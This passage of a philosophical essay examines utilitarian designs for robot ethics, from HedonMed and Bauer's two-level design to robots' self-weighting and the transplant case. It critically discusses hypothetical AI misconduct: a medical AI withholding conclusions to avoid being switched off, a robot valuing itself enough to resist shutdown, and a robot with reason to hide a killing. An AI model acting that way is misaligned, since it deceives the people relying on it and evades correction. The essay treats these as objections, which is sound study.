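A maximizing robot plays the music, while a satisficing robot rules it out because it would make Tom unhappier. The satisficing robot can choose either of the other two options and doesn't have to keep looking for something better.

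This version is gentler than ordinary utilitarianism, but Lucas and Comstock don't stick to it. In one of their examples, a medicine would relieve Paul's small, tolerable pain, but Peter will die without it. They say a doctor who follows their theory would not hesitate to put Peter first. Most people would agree, but if Paul would otherwise have had the medicine, the choice leaves him unhappier and so doesn't satisfice by their definition. In their closing sentence, they give machines a duty "to produce the greatest good", which is maximizing.

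The strict definition would also be of little use in Ruth and Sam's flat. Ruth loses 7 points on average if the robot vacuums, and Sam loses 4 if it waits, so neither option is good enough. To choose between them, the robot has to weigh one person's loss against the other's gain, as any utilitarian would.

In defense of premise 2, Lucas and Comstock ask what further duties a machine might have. The only plausible one they can think of is always deferring to a human's judgment, and they reject it because human judgment is prone to prejudice and bias. That seems too quick, because a designer might want the robot to defer for a reason that doesn't depend on people being unbiased: the robot's own judgment could be wrong in ways nobody has noticed.

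People's duties also vary with their roles. A nurse owes her own patients care that she doesn't owe to strangers. Lucas and Comstock themselves say that patients will trust care machines only if the machines always put their individual patients' welfare first. An impartial robot wouldn't always do that, since it would still choose Peter if Paul were its patient and Peter a stranger.

Premise 1 depends on the truth of consequentialism, which Lucas and Comstock say they have no space to defend fully, but they do answer the objection that moral values can't be turned into numbers. They illustrate the objection with a man who arrives fifteen minutes late for his friend's wedding and offers $15 to make up for it, which shows that he doesn't understand friendship. They reply that patients also find it odd when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from 1 to 10, but most manage it after some thought.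 This suggests that people can put numbers on their own pain, but it doesn't show that one patient's 6 is as bad as another's.

Lucas and Comstock imagine a future medical assistant called HedonMed that works this way. It would respect a patient's wishes because feeling in control is part of a happy life, and would override them on the rare occasions when welfare required it. They set aside whether such a machine would be conscious or have moral standing, and they leave any pleasure or pain of its own out of the calculation. By its "survival" they mean its continued use, since doctors will stop using a machine whose advice they can't accept.

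Lucas and Comstock conclude from this that HedonMed has a decisive reason to withhold a decision if its calculations show that everyone would find it so inhumane that they would switch the machine off. A doctor using HedonMed would then be unable to tell whether its advice was what it had calculated to be best or only what it predicted people would tolerate. Lucas and Comstock also want the machine to justify its decisions with reasons nobody reasonable could reject, and it's hard to see how it could do that while hiding some of its conclusions.

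### A theory that always gives an answer

Della Foresta is more concerned with what happens when a robot's principles conflict, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A machine's ethics must be computable and consistent, and must pick out an action in every situation.
2. A theory with several principles picks out no action when two equally weighty ones conflict.
3. Consequentialism has only one principle, so such conflicts can't arise.
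4. Consequentialism is therefore the most plausible foundation for a machine's ethics.

A person facing a moral conflict will find some way to act, but a program that reaches an error may stop and call for help, or carry on as if nothing had happened. Della Foresta illustrates the danger with two self-driving cars that can communicate, traveling side by side on a crowded motorway. Car A has five passengers and car B has one. A third car, which is not self-driving, careens toward A. If A changes speed or does nothing, more than five people are likely to be harmed. If B drives off the road, harming its one passenger, A can swerve into the empty lane. Both cars calculate that this is best, and B leaves the road.

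The plan works only if both cars are impartial. If B always protects its own passengers, it stays where it is, and A has to choose between changing speed and doing nothing. Della Foresta lists both options as harming "more than five" people, so the count doesn't favor either. Della Foresta admits that the example is simplified and that a real car would use probabilities. With better data, A might well find a difference between the options, but having a single principle doesn't guarantee that it will.

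A single principle also moves conflicts into the choice of scores, where they are harder to see. Ruth's need for sleep still competes with Sam's need for clean air, and the robot can choose between them only because someone scored a ruined rest at −10 and an asthma attack at −20. Always giving an answer is a low standard, since a robot that obeyed the oldest person in the room would hardly ever face a conflict either.

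Della Foresta takes one rival seriously, Thomas Powers's proposal for a machine that derives its rules from Immanuel Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same rule. Della Foresta calls the proposal promising, since it is computable and consistent, but rejects it mainly because it cannot rank two rules that conflict.

Like Cloos, Della Foresta answers the objection about omniscience by arguing that people are further from it than machines and can still be consistent consequentialists. A robot could use shortcuts, such as concentrating on its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting distant effects. This would save a lot of computing, but it brings back the favoritism toward those nearby that the Andersons hoped machines would avoid. The robot could still be impartial if it discounted distant effects only because they are uncertain, and not because they are distant.

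### Which theories can be programmed

Caspar Oesterheld argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that the rivals of consequentialism are very hard to state precisely. They usually distinguish between harm an agent causes and harm it allows, between direct and indirect effects, and between what the agent intends and what it merely foresees. Oesterheld thinks nobody can define these distinctions for every kind of machine.

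Nobody thinks it's wrong in itself to raise an arm and bend a finger, but it is wrong if the hand is holding a gun aimed at someone, because of what will happen next. So even opponents of consequentialism identify a killing by its consequences, and they have to say which consequences count. People decide this by intuition and tend to neglect effects that are remote in time, space or the chain of causes, whereas a machine might not think in causal chains at all.

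Oesterheld also points out that AI researchers give their agents utility and reward functions that put values on states of the world. That is weak evidence for making robots utilitarian, because engineers can put almost any rule into a reward function. Cloos wanted to penalize the Utilibot for spraying cleaner while food was out, which is a rule about an act. Some moral distinctions may be programmable too, including a rough version of the one between foreseeing harm and intending it. A planner could check whether its plan would still work if a harm didn't occur. If it wouldn't, the robot is using the harm as a means rather than causing it as a side effect.

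Utilitarians must also define their terms. Oesterheld rejects hedonism, which Lucas and Comstock accept, because it seems impossible to define pleasure for arbitrary agents without referring to their preferences. Oesterheld would have machines satisfy preferences instead, but concedes that preferences still need a simple definition and attempts one in a separate paper. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) covers computational problems for each of the main ethical traditions, including the number of possible outcomes for consequentialists, the decidability of rules for rule-followers, and the amount of data a machine would need to learn virtue.

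Oesterheld also argues, on grounds that don't depend on programming, that the people a machine affects care only about what happens to them, just as nobody asks whether a thunderstorm has good intentions. But people may want to trust a machine in ways they don't trust a thunderstorm. Nora might want a robot that never lies to her, even if a particular lie would do no harm. A robot that satisfies preferences could take this into account. Oesterheld gives a similar reply to people who fear that a utilitarian machine would do something nobody wants, arguing that the machine wouldn't do it precisely because nobody wants it. This is less reassuring when some people do want it, since the machine then has to weigh their preferences against everyone else's.

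Even if utilitarianism is the easiest theory to program, that doesn't show it is true. A robot that maximized its owner's bank balance would be even easier to program, since the bank already keeps the figures. Ease matters to engineers, who can't install a theory that nobody can write down, but they could also deal with that problem by giving the robot fewer moral decisions to make. Lucas and Comstock wrote that being well suited to machines would be an "added bonus", and that they chose their theory because they found it the most defensible.

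### Rules first, calculation second

Oesterheld accepts that even a superintelligent robot couldn't work out all the consequences of its actions, and expects any intelligent consequentialist machine to make some rules for itself. William Bauer, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, proposed a design that starts with rules. It is based on R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism. Hare thought people should live by simple moral rules most of the time and calculate consequences only when they can think carefully.

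At the first level, Bauer's robot follows a set of rules, some general and some specific to its job. If the rules don't settle what to do, and the robot has enough time and information, it moves to the second level, a utility calculator that finds the action with the best consequences. It can then build a new rule from the result.

For example, Nora's robot might have the rules "Do what Nora asks" and "Don't mop where someone is about to walk". Nora asks it to mop the kitchen before her sister arrives in ten minutes. The rules conflict, so the robot calculates that wiping up the worst stains with a dry cloth is better than either mopping or refusing. It saves this as a rule for the next time a visitor is due.

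HedonMed works in the opposite order, calculating first and falling back on rules of thumb if it lacks the time or information to finish. Lucas and Comstock give the example of a hospice patient whose relatives disagree about morphine. The patient can reasonably follow rules such as taking the medicine the doctor prescribes until someone has gathered and weighed all the facts. HedonMed would use such a rule as a stopgap and keep calculating until it had a better answer.

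The two designs differ most when a rule is clear but seems to give a bad result. Suppose a rule tells the robot to wake Nora for her ten o'clock pill, but tonight she has finally fallen asleep after two bad nights. Bauer's robot wakes her. HedonMed calculates whether the pill can wait and, if so, lets her sleep. If it wrongly calculates that the pill can wait, Nora comes to harm that the rule would have prevented. Bauer's design is better if the rules are more reliable than the calculator, which is likely while the calculator is new.

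Bauer's robot uses the calculator only if there is time, so it has no way to decide what to do when its rules conflict in an emergency. Della Foresta's motorway case is an example. An engineer could rank the rules in advance, but would need to foresee the conflicts.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to two-level theories in general, arguing that people will lose confidence in the rules if a calculation settles every conflict between them. Bauer at first replied that this doesn't matter for machines, since confidence plays no part in how they work. He later argued that a calculator could increase confidence by resolving conflicts definitively. The later answer is better because it addresses Nora's confidence, which is what matters. If she tells the robot a secret, she'll want to know how easily another rule could conflict with keeping it.

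In *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA*, Serafimova (2022) criticizes both Bauer's design for an artificial moral agent (AMA) and Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's design for a robot that learns virtues from examples. Serafimova argues that both have problems with how human cognition relates to moral reasoning, and is especially wary of analogies between human morality and a machine's copy of it. Bauer relies on such an analogy when he suggests that a machine with a robust enough set of rules can develop a "character", just as rules can become part of a person's character.

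Bauer could drop the word "character" and keep the design, since a robot can follow good rules without having a character. But the analogy also hides a practical difficulty. A person who has absorbed the rule "Don't disturb Nora when she's asleep" knows without being told that it doesn't cover a gas leak. A robot will make that exception only if someone has programmed it, or if the robot recognizes that the rule has failed and starts to calculate. Bauer's design therefore needs the robot to notice when its rules don't apply, which may take much of the understanding that the rules were supposed to replace.

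### Why the Andersons chose several duties

Anderson and Anderson did not accept act utilitarianism as a complete theory. In *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (2011), they explain that they valued it as evidence that ethics is something a machine can compute. Besides worrying about individual rights, they write in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that the theory can conflict with justice, because what people deserve depends on the past and act utilitarianism considers only future consequences.

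An article in Scientific American describes two residents of a care home who want to watch different television programs at the same time. The robot gives one of them the remote control and explains that the other got to watch a favorite program the day before. A utilitarian robot would give it to whoever would enjoy today's program more, so a resident who always enjoyed television slightly more might get the remote every day. A utilitarian could reply that the other resident's growing resentment should count too, but the robot would then be fair only because unfairness makes people unhappy.

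The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm. Each duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the situation. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. A machine can't use intuition, so the Andersons had a program learn a principle from examples.

They used a common medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade them. They scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties. In one case, a patient who understands the risk refuses an antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, and will probably suffer only mild complications.

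| Option | Respecting autonomy | Preventing harm | Doing good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Medical ethicists would accept the refusal, according to the Andersons. Simply adding up the scores, as in the last column, gives the opposite answer. (The Andersons didn't add them. Lucas and Comstock do when they explain the Andersons' medication-reminder robot, which makes it look more like a utilitarian calculator than it is.)

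There were 18 possible combinations of scores. The program received the right answers for 4 of them and found a principle that gave the right answers for the other 14. Under this principle, a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either some harm or a serious loss of benefit. The patient who refused the antibiotic had decided freely, so the doctor should accept the refusal. The test succeeded, but the problem was very small, with one kind of dilemma and only two possible actions.

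Lucas and Comstock object that the Andersons put too much trust in intuition. The exceptions people make to moral rules might be mistakes, and a program that learns from experts will learn their mistakes. They admit that HedonMed would also start with values from experts, but it could eventually overrule the experts. That is an improvement only if its calculations deserve more trust than the experts do, and Lucas and Comstock offer no test of this.

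The Andersons would keep machines out of situations where ethicists disagree about the right answer, even if this limits their use more than people would like. They also left open how many duties there are. They planned a program that would start with at least one duty and add another only when ethicists gave different verdicts on two cases that it represented identically. If it never needed a second duty, there would be a single absolute duty, but the Andersons suspected it would need more.

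## Why the robot's own interests were given no weight

Mill expected utilitarians to count their own happiness exactly as much as anyone else's. The utilitarian robots in this debate mostly do not count their own well-being. The Utilibot maximizes human well-being, and Lucas and Comstock left any pleasure or pain of HedonMed's own out of its calculations. This omission breaches impartiality if a robot has well-being, and is otherwise a harmless simplification.

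### Egoists, altruists and universalists

In symbols, the weighted sum that Gips used to evaluate a situation is

Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

where pᵢ is the amount of good that person i gets and wᵢ is that person's weight. An egoist has a weight of 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, which Gips said makes the calculations easier but "doesn't make for a pleasant fellow". An altruist has a weight of 0 for themselves and a positive weight for everyone else. A universalist, who is Gips's ideal utilitarian, weights everybody equally.

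Suppose Leo has a free evening and his sister is moving house. The numbers are invented.

| Leo's options | Leo | Sister | Egoist's score | Altruist's score | Universalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a film | +6 | 0 | **6** | 0 | 6 |
| Carry her boxes | −4 | +7 | −4 | **7** | 3 |
| Cook dinner for both | +3 | +5 | 3 | 5 | **8** |

A robot that gives its own interests no weight is an altruist in Gips's sense. Gips requires an altruist to give other people positive weights, but these can be unequal. The impartial robots that philosophers have argued for give themselves zero weight and all people equal weight.

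Gips also asked who counts as a person in the sum, but left the question open. He listed groups whose standing people have denied or disputed, such as women, strangers, people of other races, people in terminal comas, fetuses and whales, and ended with robots.

### Robots as moral saints

A strict utilitarian must give up ordinary pleasures whenever the money would do more good elsewhere. Gips pointed out that someone about to eat in a restaurant would have to ask whether the money should feed starving children instead, and someone about to go to the cinema should stay at home and pay for vaccinations. Critics say this is unrealistic for human beings, but Gips replied that a robot could live this way. Few people live as moral saints, but if programmers could make one robot behave ethically, a government or a rich philanthropist could build thousands and send them out to help. He wasn't sure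 we would like the results, and suggested that such a robot might do better as an adviser.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, explained why it might be easier for a machine than for a person to be selfless. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), a paper submitted to the symposium where Cloos presented the Utilibot, describes a mind as a set of processes that learn whatever behavior brings them rewards. Like Dietrich, Hibbard traced human selfishness to evolution, which made food, warmth and reproduction rewarding. But engineers choose a machine's rewards and needn't include any selfish ones. A slide from one of Hibbard's talks, titled *No Self-interest Value for Machines*, proposes regulating machines' values as governments regulate cars, food and household chemicals.

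Hibbard would reward machines for the long-term life satisfaction of all humans. A machine could acquire more computing power only if it predicted that the extra accuracy would make people happier overall, after allowing for the resources it took from them. (Hibbard's machines are not strict utilitarians, because they give priority to the least happy people.)

Hibbard thought that society should provide for the happiness of intelligent machines too, but that this would require nothing extra, because all they should need is "the fulfillment of serving humans well". It's not clear what "fulfillment" means. If it is only a number that guides the machine's learning, the machine has no happiness to provide for. If it is a feeling, the machine can presumably also feel unfulfilled, and a formula that includes only human happiness leaves that out.

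### Grau's argument from integrity

A well-known objection to utilitarianism is based on the strain it puts on people. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man saves his wife because she is his wife and because morality permits favoring one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Williams thought that requiring an impartial justification cuts people off from their own motives and commitments, and so attacks their integrity. Susan Wolf argued in "Moral Saints" that a person wholly devoted to morality would hardly have a self, because they would have to give up the ordinary desires and interests that make up a life.

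Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, considers whether these objections apply to machines. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Utilitarianism requires agents to set aside their own projects and commitments whenever the total good demands it.
2. Human beings need such projects to hold their lives together and make them meaningful, so this is a serious objection to utilitarianism for humans.
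3. Whether a robot has projects of this kind is largely up to whoever builds it.
4. So engineers could build a utilitarian robot with nothing of its own to give up, and the objection wouldn't apply to it.
5. If they gave a robot such projects and then required it to subordinate them to the general good, they might be wronging it.

Grau illustrates the objection with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a detective from drowning instead of a little girl because he has a 45% chance of survival and she has 11%. The detective never forgives robots for this, and says a human being would have known better. Grau interprets this as a complaint that the robot calculated at all. If a father had calculated like that, we might think he had suppressed a natural urge to save the child, but the robot had no such urge.

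Utilitarians can also answer the worry in the human case. *Utilitarian morality and the personal point of view* treats it as a worry about whether obeying impartial moral demands is always rational, so utilitarianism can still be correct about what morality demands. Grau notes that Wolf similarly thinks we need not always do what morality requires. According to Grau, Cloos's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure doesn't help here, because even if the husband acts on love without calculating, utilitarianism still has to justify his love by its good effects.

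Step 3 is the weakest step, as Grau partly admits by saying "largely". A robot that learns for years in Nora's house might develop something like commitments that nobody planned. Step 3 also fails for machines that start out as people. Hibbard imagined humans moving their minds into superior computers, on the condition that they accept new values, which would gradually make them unlearn selfish behavior. They would give up the projects that Williams and Wolf wanted to protect.

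Step 4 addresses the husband's complaint but not the wife's. Williams wrote that the wife might have hoped her husband would save her simply because she was his wife. Nora might likewise hope that her robot of ten years would help her before a stranger, and removing the robot's attachments makes that less likely. Grau's argument shows only that utilitarianism need not be bad for the robot. He opposes robots that treat humans according to utilitarian principles, because of what they might do to people.

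### When a zero weight makes a difference

Suppose Nora's oven needs scrubbing, and a clean oven is worth 2 points to her. If the robot has no well-being, its entry in the sum is 0 whatever its weight, so the altruist's formula and the universalist's give the same answer, and leaving the robot out just saves effort.

Now suppose that the fumes cause the robot 50 points of suffering. If its suffering has the same weight as a human's, scrubbing scores 2 − 50 = −48, and the robot leaves the oven dirty. If its suffering has a weight of zero, scrubbing scores +2, and the robot scrubs. Giving real suffering a weight of zero abandons impartiality, so classic utilitarians would object. Bentham wrote that what matters is whether a being can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk, and the contemporary utilitarian Peter Singer has used the same test to argue that animals count morally.

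People are allowed to sacrifice themselves, so it may seem that a robot could too. Strictly speaking, act utilitarianism doesn't permit this when the sacrifice costs more than it achieves. Meacham, in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, gives the example of a parent who could work overtime to buy a child a birthday present:

| Option | Parent | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime | 10 | 10 | 20 |
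| One week of overtime | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Two weeks of overtime | 7 | 12 | 19 |

For an act utilitarian, any overtime is wrong because it lowers total well-being. The philosopher Theodore Sider proposed a more lenient rule, on which an act is permissible if it does the most good for everyone, including the agent, or the most good for everyone except the agent. Under this rule the parent may skip overtime or work two weeks of it, but oddly may not work just one. Gips's altruist must work the two weeks, because only the child's well-being counts. If a third week would lower the parent's well-being to 1 and raise the child's to 12.1, the altruist would have to work that too. A robot that could suffer but gave itself no weight would likewise have to accept any loss to itself for the smallest gain to a person.

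Meacham thinks the parent's sacrifice is permissible because the parent consents to it. The parent may decide how much of their own good to disregard, and one week is as acceptable as two. This explanation counts against giving zero weight to the interests of a robot that can suffer, because the robot hasn't agreed to a weight that its engineers fixed before they first switched it on.

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, another paper from the 2005 symposium, Susan Anderson recommends starting with machines that only advise people about how to treat other people. A machine that acts on moral principles has to take into account whether it counts morally itself, which she thinks will be very hard to determine. An adviser can do its job without an answer. Gips also suggested building advisers, as an alternative to releasing thousands of saints.

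### How a robot that counts for nothing protects itself

A robot that gives its own interests zero weight will still avoid risking itself for small benefits, because people lose something when it breaks. Suppose Nora has left some cushions in the garden and it starts to rain. Having the robot bring them in is worth 5 points to her, but there is a 10% chance that the rain will ruin its electronics afterward. The robot's help is worth 2 points a day to Nora, and a replacement would take 60 days to arrive, so she would lose 120 points if it broke. The expected loss is 12 points, so the robot leaves the cushions outside.

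| Situation | Benefit to Nora now | Expected loss of future help | Total for going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushions, replacement in 60 days | +5 | 0.1 × 120 = 12 | −7 |
| Cushions, replacement the next day | +5 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | +4.8 |
| Nora has fallen in the garden, replacement in 60 days | +300 | 0.1 × 120 = 12 | +288 |

In the first case the robot stays indoors to protect itself so that it can look after Nora, though its own survival isn't counted in the sum. It therefore doesn't need a separate law of self-protection like the one Asimov gave his robots.

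The robot decides how much risk to take based on an estimate of its own usefulness, which can be wrong. If it wrongly put its help at 20 points a day, it would value itself at 1,200 points, more than the 1,000 that separate death from neutral on Cloos's scale. It would still go out to help Nora at a 10% risk to itself, but at a 90% risk it would stay inside and leave her on the ground. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off whenever it calculated that she was better off with it running. Giving the robot's own interests no weight therefore doesn't guarantee that it will defer to people.

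The second row of the table shows a remedy. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) recommends continuously backing up a robot's memory elsewhere and giving it a mass-produced body that is easy to replace. She argues that nobody would then have to hesitate over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. The robot would have little reason to hesitate either, since Nora would lose at most a day's help if it were destroyed.

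### Servants or slaves

Gips dismissed Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves", but his own saintly robots would spend every moment working for others. Unlike slaves, they needn't obey orders. In Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", bullies order a robot called Andrew to take himself apart. He can't refuse, because his duty to obey ranks above his duty to protect himself, and he can't fight back without risking harm to them. Someone from the family he serves rescues him. A utilitarian robot that gave its own interests no weight would have refused the order, because its future help to the family would be worth more than the bullies' amusement.

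Susan Anderson would probably find this refusal unsatisfactory. She argues that Andrew meets most or all of the tests that philosophers have proposed for moral standing. He seems to enjoy his woodwork and to suffer, he is aware of himself, and he wants to be free. She concludes that laws allowing humans to destroy him on a whim are immoral. The utilitarian robot gets the right result here, but only while it is useful. If Andrew were old and the family had already ordered his replacement, the calculation might come out in the bullies' favor.

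Anderson also argues that people should treat humanlike robots with respect even if the robots have no moral standing. The argument follows Immanuel Kant, who thought animals had no standing but held that people who are cruel to them become hard toward other people. In the story, the bullies go on to insult Andrew's human rescuer. A robot could take this effect into account without giving its own interests any weight, by counting the harm that the bullies may later do to humans.

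By "slaves" Bryson means servants that people own, and she insists that nobody should build a robot that is owed anything. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2016) likewise concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". Bryson argues that owners determine a robot's goals, so it can't be frustrated unless someone gives it goals it can't meet, and can't mind frustration unless someone programs it to. A robot could detect abuse, report it and even avoid the abuser without suffering. Her main concern is for people. Time and money spent on a robot's supposed feelings are lost to other humans, and companies or armies may blame a machine for what they built it to do.

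In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007), a philosopher and utilitarian, thinks engineers may one day build robots that are persons and that it could still be permissible to have them do our laundry. The robots would have to want to do laundry from the start, as retrievers want to fetch, so unlike slaves they wouldn't be working against their will. Changing an existing person's desires to make them servile would be wrong, but when a robot is created already wanting to do laundry, nobody exists beforehand whose desires are changed.

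The usual objection is that it would then be fine to engineer humans who love menial work, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen replies that it's hard to say whom this would harm. If the engineers had made a robot that loved sculpture, it would have been a different robot, and the laundry robot would never have existed. He grants that if they can build only one, it may be better to build the sculptor. But adding a contented laundry robot doesn't seem to make the world worse.

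In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine with buttons for making different kinds of people. One button makes a person who enjoys nothing more than making others happy. This person is close to Gips's moral saint, but enjoys the role. While things go well, the weight given to such a robot's interests hardly matters, because whatever pleases people also pleases the robot.

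The weight given to a robot's interests also matters when its help is no longer needed. Petersen says that if people stopped wearing clothes, we would owe laundry robots some unnecessarily dirty washing, and that switching such a robot off would raise the same questions as human euthanasia. If a robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery. A formula that gives robots no weight would allow all of these wrongs. Giving them full weight is awkward too, because a utilitarian could then increase total well-being by filling warehouses with happy laundry robots, perhaps at the expense of people. Petersen acknowledges that his argument leads to unsolved problems about how many lives to create. He also admits feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" about some of the buttons, and wants a wide margin for error because people would have a strong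 financial motive to believe him.

Bryson's policy avoids these difficulties as long as useful robots can be built without feelings. Grau largely agrees with her. He sees nothing wrong with making machines to serve us if they lack morally relevant features, and he thinks we may have a duty to leave those features out where the machines would do the work equally well without them.

### How sentient robots should treat one another

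Grau does think that some robots should be utilitarian in how they treat each other. He distinguishes robots that can merely feel from robots that also have an individual identity, which might involve self-awareness, responding to reasons or choosing freely. He argues that a robot with an individual identity should be protected from being sacrificed for the greater good, as a human should. Sentient robots without one should follow utilitarian principles in treating each other, and he thinks we should treat them that way too.

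Grau bases this on a view of animals that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed without fully accepting. On that view, nobody may sacrifice a human being for others' benefit, but people may sacrifice an animal if the total benefit is greater than the animal's loss. Suppose ten sentient robots work in a boiler room, and one could hold a burning valve shut, suffering 30 points of pain to spare each of the other nine 4 points. That would spare the others 36 points in total, so under Grau's proposal the robot should hold the valve. Each robot's suffering counts in the sum, but no robot has a right against being sacrificed for a greater total benefit.

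Grau finds the idea natural partly because robots in films act as teams and seem to have no ego. But robots can act as a team and still feel pain separately. The robot at the valve suffers all 30 points, even if it has no concept of itself, and the other nine feel none. Grau's proposal would be easier to accept if the robots shared a single stream of experience, because the one that suffered would also feel the relief.

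Grau mentions the further difficulty that it may be wrong to inflict great suffering on one animal to slightly reduce the suffering of many others. The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks it is wrong, and Grau is inclined to agree. The boiler room looks like such a case. He maintains only that the right way to treat most animals, and robots like them, is closer to utilitarianism than the right way to treat human beings.

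### Whether AI systems have interests

Whether it is harmless to give a robot's interests no weight depends on the robot, and the proposed tests can produce different results. Bentham's test is whether a being can suffer. Petersen suspects that moral consideration can begin once a creature learns by comparing how it "wants" things to be with how it represents them, and that it grows by degrees. A fairly simple learning robot might meet Petersen's standard without feeling anything.

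Behavior is poor evidence of feeling. Anderson notes that however convincingly a robot talked about its wishes, skeptics would say that someone had programmed it to talk that way. Language models make the problem worse because they learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings.

Bryson wrote in 2016 that no existing AI system suffered. Some developers have since become less sure about their own systems. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks in tests and showed apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. That August it let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, and presented the change as an easy precaution in case they did.

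A utilitarian robot could include this uncertainty in its expected utility calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the robot can suffer, and that if it can, scrubbing Nora's oven would cause it 50 points of suffering. The expected suffering is half a point. Nora's 2 points outweigh that, so the robot scrubs. If the chance were above 4%, the robot should leave the oven alone. Nobody knows how to measure this chance, but an engineer who leaves the robot out of the calculation is treating the chance as zero.

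## Whether a utilitarian robot would sacrifice one person for others

Grau's main objection to utilitarian robots concerns the people they act on. Even if engineers can build a robot with no projects of its own to give up, they don't design those people. However the robot is built, a large enough gain to some people could lead it to do something terrible to someone else. Grau thinks this makes a utilitarian robot unsuitable even as an adviser on how people should treat one another.

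### Separate persons

Grau takes the objection from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Laid out in steps, it is:

1. A person can reasonably accept a loss now in return for a larger gain later.
2. Utilitarians apply the same principle to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's joys and sufferings as if they belonged to one person, and who prefers the largest total.
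3. But in a society, one person may suffer the loss while others get the gain.
4. So the reason for accepting the loss in step 1 no longer applies.

Rawls wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Cloos explained long-term utility with the example of a visit to the dentist, where the person who sits through the discomfort is also the one who avoids the toothache. If Sam had to sit in the chair so that Ruth would avoid a toothache, he could fairly ask how he benefited.

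The argument undermines an analogy between a society and a single life, but utilitarians don't have to rely on that analogy. They can say that everyone's well-being matters equally, so a loss to one person matters less than the same loss to each of five, while admitting that nobody compensates the person who is sacrificed. To show that adding up well-being across people is a mistake, critics need a case where it gives a clearly wrong answer.

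### The surgeon and the health scale

The usual example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and transplanting his organs. In Grau's version, the healthy person is lonely and unhappy, so his death would cause little loss of happiness, while the five would go on to have much more. Utilitarianism seems to require the surgeon to kill him. Grau thinks it is natural to describe this as violating the man's right to non-interference, whether the surgeon is a human or a robot.

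Utilibot 1.0 tracks only one person, so adding its health scores across people extends Cloos's design. Suppose the healthy man is at the top of the robot's scale, which runs from −1000 (death) to +1000, and each patient would recover to +600.

| Option | Healthy man | Five patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | +1000 | 5 × (−1000) | −4000 |
| Take his organs | −1000 | 5 × (+600) | +2000 |

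The man loses 2,000 points and each patient gains 1,600, so the robot would kill him to save as few as two people.

Smaller benefits can also outweigh a death. If the score falls evenly between Cloos's −800 for a temperature of 104°F and −1000 for 108°F, each degree is worth 50 points. Lowering 41 people's fevers from 105°F to 104°F is then worth 2,050 points, more than the life of someone in perfect health. A person already at −900 loses only 100 points by dying, so lowering three fevers by a degree would outweigh that death.

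Scoring each day separately would account for the fact that a fever lasts a few days while death is permanent. A healthy man with 40 years ahead of him would lose about 29 million points by dying, while lowering a three-day fever by one degree gains the patient 150. The robot would now have to lower about 195,000 fevers to outweigh his death. That's more sensible, but if the robot only adds up finite scores, enough small benefits will always outweigh a death. The transplant case hardly changes, because the five patients gain years as well.

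Societies accept some trades of this kind. They let people drive at speeds that will certainly kill someone, because it saves everybody time. But the people who bear that risk mostly share the benefit, and nobody selects the victim in advance, whereas a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs selects a victim who gets nothing in return.

### How utilitarians reply

Utilitarians often point to side effects. If people heard that surgeons killed healthy visitors for their organs, they would stay away from hospitals. Suppose a hospital serves 100,000 people and one in 10,000 dies from avoiding it. Killing a visitor to save five patients would then lead to ten more deaths.

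This reply works better for robots than for surgeons. A surgeon might kill once and keep it secret, but thousands of robots may run the same software, so they would all act the same way in the same situation. Somebody would eventually find out, and owners would stop trusting their robots and switch them off.

The reply makes the killing wrong only because of how other people would react. If the robot could be sure that nobody would ever know, there would be no such side effects, and it would have no reason not to kill. The robot would also have a reason to hide what it had done.

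Other utilitarians accept that killing the man would be right in the case as described. They say it seems monstrous because such killings almost always turn out badly in real life. They can also point out that the five patients are separate persons too, and that each will die if the surgeon does nothing. Grau, who objects to sacrificing people who are "innocent and unwilling", would probably reply that the man has not consented. The man doesn't owe anyone his organs, so if the surgeon leaves him alone, the five are unlucky but nobody has wronged them. Utilitarians deny that this difference matters in itself, and it is hard to see what further argument would persuade either side.

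An engineer who accepts that it can be right to kill one person for organs that save five could still forbid robots to kill, because robots make mistakes. Suppose that when a robot believes it has found a genuine transplant case, it is right one time in ten. If it is right, it saves a net four lives, and if it is wrong, it kills one person for nothing. On average it loses half a life each time it acts (0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5). But it would save more lives than it loses if it were right more than one time in five, which is a low standard for a good medical robot. Fallibility alone therefore gives weak support to a ban, and a utilitarian engineer would also have to cite the side effects of letting robots kill. Whether a ban on killing can apply to a machine, which may not be a moral agent, is a separate dispute.

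### The rescue in *I, Robot*

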